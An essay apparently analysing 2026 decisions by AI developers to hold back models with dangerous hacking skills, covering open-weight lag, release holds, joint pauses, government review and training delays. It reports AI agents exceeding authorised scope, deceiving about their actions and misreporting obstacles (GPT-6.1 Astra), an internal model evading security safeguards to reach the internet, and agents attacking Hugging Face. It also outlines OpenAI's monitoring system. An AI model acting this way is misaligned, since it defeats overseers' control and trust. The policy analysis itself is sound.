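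Other models may have come close even earlier. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when the user gave it more help. If that is right, people with enough skill to guide such a model already had some of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied the skill from Mythos Preview, since only selected organisations could use that model and GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Anthropic announced it was holding Mythos Preview back. The two companies probably developed the skill in parallel, and OpenAI may well have already had GPT-5.5 internally when Anthropic made the announcement.

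### How far behind open-weight models are

In July AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The best of the newer models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on short tasks, but only one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

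In Epoch AI's October estimate, the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. On this measure, no open-weight model had quite caught up with Mythos Preview more than six months after its announcement. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

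Measures of general ability tend to show a smaller gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the public release of the first closed model with an equal or better score and the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It had already passed the original Fable 5, the model whose public release ended Anthropic's hold less than five months earlier.

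| What the test measures | Date of the estimate | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (Raschka) | November 2026 | About 2 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

General scores may overstate the capability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. One explanation is that developers tune their models to the public tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects this of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and calls it "benchmaxxing" (Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*). However, Epoch AI's October figure for hacking predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that gap may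 have narrowed since.

All these lags are counted from the day a closed model became public. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, so its capability existed before the count began. For people defending a computer network, the shortest plausible lag matters more than the average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

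### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking skills.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, in stages. In the most serious outcome, the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this with 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did not achieve it with any, though it made more progress through the stages than GLM-5.2.

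Kimi K3 also trailed on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the attack in one of its ten runs, which no AI model had managed before April. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once somebody gave it a way in. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

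An open-weight model caught up on this one task in under four months, though not reliably. It was much further behind at turning browser flaws into attacks, the skill that had most alarmed people about Mythos Preview. A model has no single $R$, because a rival can match some of its skills long before others.

The comparison also makes Kimi K3 look less useful to attackers than it is. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal may well prefer it to a more capable model that refuses to help.

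A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's July tests suggest repeated attempts can be cheap. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although these models don't perform equally well. Real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no active defenders and raises no alarm when an attempt fails.

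Clark argues that most AI policy ideas rely on control over a small number of developers, who can filter requests and check who their customers are. Delaying a release relies on the same control, which powerful open-weight models undermine.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026, two developers held back a similar dangerous capability. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the existing methods wouldn't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

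The companies don't say in the statement whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't calculate how far ahead one was. They say they made both discoveries "in recent months", which suggests a short lead. As with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, one company's restraint would have caused little delay if the other had published.

Instead, both companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. This is good evidence that rivals can hold back the same kind of capability at the same time. It may be an unusually easy case, though, because neither company has to give up a product to keep a mathematical method secret.

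A company can keep an attack method secret and still sell the model that found it, as long as customers can't get the model to find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop such attacks.

The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Even the announcement has a drawback, since other developers now know that there is something to find. But without some explanation, few organisations would hurry to replace cryptography that appears to work.

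### Clauses on rivals' releases

A developer may see little point in holding back a model once a rival has released a similar one without safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, forbids OpenAI from deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development. But in April 2025, OpenAI updated the policy to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

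OpenAI set itself four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The wording may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* names Astra as the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic has less need for a special exception, because its February 2026 policy already dropped hard commitments.

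The exception is based on marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. OpenAI made comparisons of this kind in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Zhang recounts that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI still concluded in its report that the release could add new biological risks. Newer open-weight models are far more capable, but the example shows that even close substitutes don't always eliminate marginal risk.

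Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. Small increases in risk can add up. If ten developers in turn each raise the risk by 5 percent, considering that too small to matter, the total rises by 63 percent. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether an increase is meaningful.

The argument from marginal risk applies better to misuse by customers than to other dangers. If a model escapes from its developer's test environment and damages other companies' systems, the availability of similar models elsewhere does not reduce the damage.

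On a narrow reading, the clause would rarely apply to the most capable models. GPT-5.5 had guardrails, so its release gave other developers no reason to drop theirs. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block attacks, but the model was too weak at turning flaws into attacks to justify releasing a much stronger one without safeguards. The clause is most likely to matter if an open-weight model fully catches up with the most capable models.

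### What a short hold can still do

Supporters of waiting can reply that even a few weeks help. Before GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic's Glasswing partners had already begun finding and fixing flaws in important software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and many people in the industry see it the same way. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August letter whose signatories wanted to use "the defenders' window" to make computer systems much more secure.

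But a hold provides only part of that window. By late October, more than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, no open-weight model had quite matched it on Epoch AI's index. The hold covered the first 63 days of that period. After that, attackers could buy access to Fable 5, and defenders depended on its misuse filters to block the dangerous skills. A developer without good filters would have had to keep holding the model to give defenders the same protection.

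A hold may also delay rivals that rely on distillation, a practice AI companies take seriously. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* describes a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing intelligence to detect distillation by Chinese laboratories. The report came out the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Suppose a rival would need 8 months to match a model on its own, but only 5 months once it can buy access to the model. It then catches up after

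$$\min(8,\ H+5)$$

months, where $H$ is now the length of the hold in months. If the leader releases immediately, the rival needs 5 months. A two-month hold delays it to month 7, and a three-month hold to month 8. Any longer hold makes no difference, because the rival would get there alone.

It is unclear how much real rivals depend on distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. This would make sense if the models Kimi K3 learned from refused to write attacks, since it would have had no such answers to learn from. In that case, the leading developer's misuse filters hold back its imitators as well as its customers. However, distillation can't explain GPT-5.5's capabilities, and delaying a release does little to slow a rival that does its own research.

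Neither delaying a release nor building safeguards in advance stops rivals from releasing similar models. Even if Anthropic had had perfect filters ready in February 2026, OpenAI would still have released GPT-5.5 in April. An attacker can avoid both a hold and early filters by using an unprotected rival model, so the existence of rivals is not, by itself, a reason to prefer early filters to a hold.

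Defences outside the AI developer, such as repairs to vulnerable software, protect people whichever model an attacker uses. A company that has repaired a flaw is safe from attacks on that flaw, whether the attacker uses Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 or no AI at all.

The cryptography findings show the value of starting such work early. Mathematicians designed post-quantum cryptography because they were worried about quantum computers, but the replacement standards rest on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses don't affect them. So when the two companies reported their findings, the US government already had a replacement to recommend. Most of the switching still had to be done. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

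## Commercial pressure and the length of holds

Once a rival releases a similar model, a developer that is still holding its own back starts to lose customers. This shortens $P$, the longest delay the developer will accept. The earlier example assumed that $P$ was 3 months. Companies' actions in 2026 give some idea of the real figure and of what might lengthen it.

### What a hold costs

A hold delays some sales and loses others. A customer who wanted the model in March may still buy it in June, but other customers sign up with a rival, and a business that has rebuilt its software around the rival's model may not come back. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, warn that pausing might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, weaken its market position and attract bad publicity.

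The developer has also paid for chips to run the model for customers. Alaga and Schuett advise companies to plan other projects for computers that a pause leaves idle, and to avoid promising release dates. When a company is holding back a finished model, the easiest project is probably more AI research using that model. The company then gets some value from its investment, but it also widens the internal-public gap.

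Suppose a developer will accept a total loss of $B$ before it gives up and releases the model. Each month of waiting costs it $a$ in postponed sales and $b$ in customers and market position lost to rivals. The longest hold it will bear is then

$$P = \frac{B}{a+b}.$$

If $B$ is 600 million dollars, $a$ is 100 million and $b$ is 200 million, all invented figures, the developer waits 2 months. If rivals start releasing better models more often and $b$ doubles, it waits 1.2 months.

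Rivals were releasing models often in late 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. A nine-week hold like the one on Claude Mythos Preview would have been long enough to span all four releases.

A rival can also put pressure on a delay from its first day. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight model in years, and Moonshot launched its Kimi K2 model the same day, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. OpenAI still waited until August to release its model.

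Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks delay harms a whole country. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues for distributing powerful AI widely instead of centralising it. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes his written warning that rules delaying new models by as little as a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" in the competition with China.

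A month's delay would use up a seventh of American models' average lead over Chinese ones, or a quarter of their narrowest lead, according to Epoch AI's estimates. American companies could lose customers and influence as a result. But they would keep the technology they had already built, and foreign rivals that train on their models' answers would get those answers a month later.

Meta also has a commercial interest in the question. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta planned to resume releasing some open models.

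Zuckerberg objects much more to delays that governments impose on companies than to delays that companies choose. In a post on X in September, he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent, an AI that carries out tasks for its user, "for several months to focus on safety and security" (Zuckerberg, 2026). He thinks the market already rewards caution, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask and companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. He therefore expects developers that neglect alignment to fall behind.

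This argument is persuasive for faults that annoy the customer, but much less so for a model that helps customers attack somebody else. An attacker would see the dangerous capability as a reason to buy the model, and the victims have no say in the purchase. Liability might make up for this, but only if courts can trace the attack to the model and the developer can afford the damages.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

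On 28 September 2026, two weeks after Zuckerberg's post, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but it had faults that customers would have disliked. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported a cancellation, while Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, calls the decision a delay.

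*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and how it reported its actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gives more detail from the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. During assigned tasks, the model used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignment without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception", trying to hide what it had or hadn't done.

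Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI could not simply remove this behaviour and keep the persistence it wanted to sell, because an agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles finishes more tasks but sometimes does so by using systems it has no permission to use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also rarely given up.

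The timing was awkward for OpenAI, whose annual developer conference was the next day and where it could have announced the model. But OpenAI was also under pressure not to release it. The company had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it had paused some training. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump on 29 September. Launching a model that it knew acted without permission would have risked OpenAI's reputation with both customers and the government.

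The cancellation also did OpenAI fairly little commercial harm. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old and still the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. OpenAI then launched two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra, so customers still got something new. When releases come quickly, a company loses less by skipping a single version, because the next one is only weeks away, though it loses more by holding a model for a long time, because rivals overtake it sooner.

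OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Customers who wanted a better flagship model got one between 17 and 47 days later than they would have if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new model as the one for customers' "hardest projects". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price and tightened the cyber safeguards, and that the company said the tighter safeguards might hinder some legitimate security research.

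OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which presumably means misreporting an obstacle that stopped the model from finishing a task. One of the faults OpenAI found in September was similar. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, had warned after the cancellation that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Good scores for GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be more convincing if they came from tests that its engineers had not used while fixing the model.

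Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the model ended too soon. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements. Ending tasks too soon is the opposite of the persistence that had worried Jain. This may be a coincidence, but training a model to respect limits can make it stop too early. Late changes also leave outsiders less time to test the version that customers will use.

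Other academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision too. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, thought it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

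### How long holds have lasted

OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking skills, but would eventually release it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

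| Model | Length of the hold | Reason | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | About 9 months, 2019 | Fear of misuse | Release in stages, up to the full version | Solaiman and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 63 days, 2026 | Hacking skills | Release of Fable 5, a similar model with filters | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 19 days, 2026 | Government directive after researchers got past a filter | Return with a new classifier, after a government review | Anthropic |
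| Muse agent (Meta) | Several months | Safety and security | Release | Zuckerberg |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | At least 24 days, 2026 | Hacking skills | Release with stronger protections | Axios; OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 50 days until its successor, 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra instead | Japan Today; EconoTimes |
| New frontier models (Anthropic) | Announced 30 November 2026 | Misuse classifiers not good enough | No end date set | Amodei |

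The 2026 holds with known start and end dates lasted between 19 and 63 days. The longest hold in the table, on GPT-2, came before OpenAI sold access to its models, so the company had much less revenue to lose.

These lengths don't measure $P$ directly. When a developer ends a hold because the safeguard is ready, we learn only that it was willing to wait at least that long. We would learn more from a hold that a developer abandoned before finishing the safeguard, but a company has little reason to announce one. The table also cannot include models that a developer should have held back but released on schedule. The table is good evidence that large companies will wait for weeks, but very weak evidence about whether they would wait for a year.

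### Anthropic's dropped commitment

A developer might try to lengthen $P$ by publicly promising to wait, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Anthropic's early safety policy contained the best-known such promise. Many readers took it to mean that Anthropic would stop whenever its safeguards fell behind, even if it had to do so alone. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment.

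Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, gives his personal reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His main reason is the length of the pause that the old policy could have required. That policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models' weights against state-backed attackers once the models reached certain capabilities. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that the models would reach those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar. He doesn't think Anthropic should do either while other developers carry on.

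He also doubts that a company pausing alone would persuade others to stop. Anthropic had spent more than nine months in what he calls a "grey zone" over biological weapons, unable to show whether the risk was low or high. He argues that a company that paused at such a point would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

Finally, Karnofsky thinks the old commitment had begun to distort the company's work. The earlier security target, ASL-3, had been achievable, and staff worked urgently towards it. For the next level, they could either try long shots that would probably waste effort or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. He also mentions "distortive pressures" on risk assessment. If calling a model dangerous would oblige a company to stop for years, the people assessing the model have a strong incentive to conclude that it is safe.

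Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. Under METR's original explanation of them, a developer could continue if other developers' work posed unacceptable risks, as long as it had exhausted other options and openly told its employees, board and government that it was no longer scaling safely. He can imagine situations where pausing unilaterally would be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company committed to doing so.

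Critics reply that companies will do the wrong thing when the time comes unless they have made strict commitments in advance, and that a vague policy leaves room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky accepts that this criticism is fair but limited. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the dropped commitment among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

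The record partly supports the critics. Karnofsky himself believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the old policy. A promise seems to help when the safeguard is demanding but achievable, as that one was, and to fail when keeping the promise would mean stopping alone for years. Anthropic has in effect conceded that, for security against states, $P$ is shorter than $L$, the time the safeguard takes to build. A developer in that position needs a head start, because it will not hold the model back long enough to build the safeguard.

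### What a rise in the share price can show

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was the company's first major decision about a model since its shares had begun trading earlier that month. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not punish the company for its caution.

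This counts against a simple version of the pressure argument, in which a company loses its investors' support as soon as it delays a release. Perhaps shareholders thought the delay made a disastrous incident less likely, or took it as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

But the rise may have had other causes. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have been reacting to those. To separate the effects, an analyst would first subtract the movement of the whole market and of similar companies, then compare the remainder with the share's usual daily swings. If a newly listed share's daily movements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percent, it rises or falls by 7 percent or more about one day in six. If the standard deviation is 2 percent, a move that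 large is very rare. Anthropic's shares had not traded for long enough to show which figure is closer to theirs.

An opening price also reflects only the first trades of the day, and this delay only set back the training of a model with no customers yet by a few weeks. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would react if Anthropic kept a finished product off the market for a year while Google sold a better one.

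### Agreeing to wait together

Developers could wait longer if their rivals waited too. Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme with five steps.

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also pauses the development and release of similar models and the publication of related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause the same activities.
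4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, guards it more closely against theft, studies why it failed and builds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards meet a safety threshold.

Under the scheme, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale. They can't do this with open-weight models, so Alaga and Schuett propose that participants keep the weights of their most advanced models private.

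In the formula, a joint pause removes most of $b$, because customers have no better model to switch to. The developer that would wait 2 months alone could then wait 6. A joint pause also lengthens $R$, the time until others release a similar capability, because the companies that would have released it are waiting too. A promise by one company might change $P$, but not $b$ or $R$.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with each other, though a company could break it and pay the penalty. In the third, a shared auditor tests every participant's models and tells all the developers when to stop and when to resume. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, but they expect companies to join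 only if they trust the auditor and their main competitors join too. If several auditors apply different tests, a company that has fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up.

The legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. If the leading AI companies agreed to keep their best models off the market, customers would have less choice and might pay more for the older ones, and a good motive might not protect the companies in court. Alaga and Schuett report this concern about both US and EU law. They suspect that separate contracts between each developer and a third party would avoid the problem, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership. They also note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance, but say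 they are not antitrust experts.

By September 2026 several of the necessary participants seemed willing. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) recounts that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for "pacing" AI development that month. Zuckerberg did not, and *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports his view that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own technology. A joint pause without Meta or the Chinese developers would still slow the companies with the most capable models, but $b$ would shrink less, and every month of waiting would bring the developers outside the pause closer to releasing the same capability.

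### Holds imposed by governments

A government can make a company wait whether or not the company can bear the delay. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the result works as a licensing system in practice.

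An order like the one in June stops the developer from ending the hold early by declaring its own safeguard good enough, but it doesn't make the hold any cheaper. Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their models during those 19 days, so Anthropic bore the whole of $b$. An order can also last too long or rest on a mistake. Anthropic found that weaker models already on sale could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the order. A company may also report fewer problems if it expects to lose its product after reporting one.

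A developer loses less if the government asks it to start with a limited release rather than hold the model back entirely, because it keeps some customers and can learn from how they use the model. The request might also make waiting easier to explain to investors. But rivals gain while the company waits, unless the government asks the same of them.

The executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. This would add at most a month to a hold, and nothing if the government tested the model while the developer was still running its own tests. A month is long enough for a repair like the new Fable 5 classifier, which took under three weeks, but much too short to build a new kind of safeguard.

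In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that Meta was the only major US developer still refusing federal review. The administration then missed its own 1 August deadline to announce the details of its plans. In his August essay, Zuckerberg argued for close collaboration with the government "rather than a rigid process and review timeline". A flexible arrangement would suit an unusual model better than a fixed 30 days, but if the same fixed period applies to everyone, no company loses customers to a domestic rival by respecting it.

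Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has backed a stronger version. According to Tech Times UK, it would create an independent body to review advanced models before public release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government oversight. That authority doesn't approve individual products before launch, so an AI version would go further. Zuckerberg told Trump in August that he opposed the plan, and the administration was still considering it in early September.

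A common review would probably do more than the other government measures to let American companies hold models back longer, provided that it could delay a release until the safeguards were ready. Each company would know that its domestic rivals faced the same wait, and none could decide for itself that its safeguards were ready. But a foreign developer such as Moonshot could still publish a model's weights at any time.

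## Delaying training or internal use instead of release

Most of the delays described so far kept a finished model from customers. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began to slow down at earlier stages by pausing some training, postponing a training run and limiting what their own staff and systems could do with new models. These steps address some dangers that delaying release does not.

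### What an earlier delay covers

A company that postpones pretraining has no new, more dangerous model for thieves to steal or its staff to use. Thieves can still copy its older models, and staff can still misuse them.

Pausing training at a later stage achieves less because the weights already exist. The main benefit is that the model stops acting inside the training system. Developers now train models partly by having them run code and use software tools, so a model could escape from a training run much as OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July.

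A company can also finish training a model and then restrict its internal use. It might bar staff from running the model for a while, or only from using it for certain work, such as research on the next model. This lets the company test the model before relying on it, but the weights are on its servers either way.

| What the company delays | Theft of the new weights | Harm from use inside the company | Misuse by customers |
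|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Later training | Possible | Less likely | Unlikely |
| Internal use | Possible | Less likely | Unlikely if release waits too |
| General release | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

None of these delays stops a rival from training and releasing a similar model. Postponing training may even hurt a company more than holding back a finished model, since the company can't use a model in its own research until it has trained it.

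### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI restricted its internal use of models immediately after the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume.

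On 7 August, OpenAI gave another reason to slow down. It had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack at the level OpenAI's safety policy calls Critical. The company said it "cannot rule out" such capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

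OpenAI therefore kept a version of an if-then commitment, and it acted on suspicion. Waiting for proof might have taken months, as Anthropic found when it could neither confirm nor rule out a danger from biological weapons. The commitment was also fairly easy to keep because OpenAI needed only weeks to respond, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have stopped that company for years.

By 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest security, but many projects involving Astra or hacking remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Engineers moved safety and alignment projects first. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training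 after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman, who wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

OpenAI spent much of the time on monitoring and containment. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the most advanced training runs, and had missed some of the runs in which models used tools. In the new system, quick classifiers first check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

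This monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored activity by roughly 20 percent. On a fixed budget, a company could run its models only about 83 percent as much as before, so the safeguard slows research long after the pause ends. Engineers also separated projects more strictly, so that a model breaking out of one part of the system would not automatically reach the internet or other internal networks.

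OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. By then it had introduced the new monitoring, begun moving research to the more secure systems and strengthened the public version's protections against harmful hacking. Only 16 days before the release, many Astra projects had not yet met the new security standard. A longer delay would have postponed a lot of sales. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers soon used Astra so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

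OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had spent August trying to prevent this kind of escape, so either the new controls had a gap or the company had not yet applied them everywhere.

### Anthropic's training delay

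In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November it announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of Amodei's essay, in which he writes that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard.

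The six weeks in the essay apply to pretraining, although Johnson reports that they apply to the model's release. Anthropic's pause on general release is a separate decision.

If Anthropic delays training or internal use as well as release, the gap between its internal and public models widens more slowly than if it delays release alone. The AI Futures post criticised delays to public deployment but made an exception for companies that also slow development and internal use. Anthropic has moved some way towards meeting that condition.

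Anthropic's rivals, however, were not waiting. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

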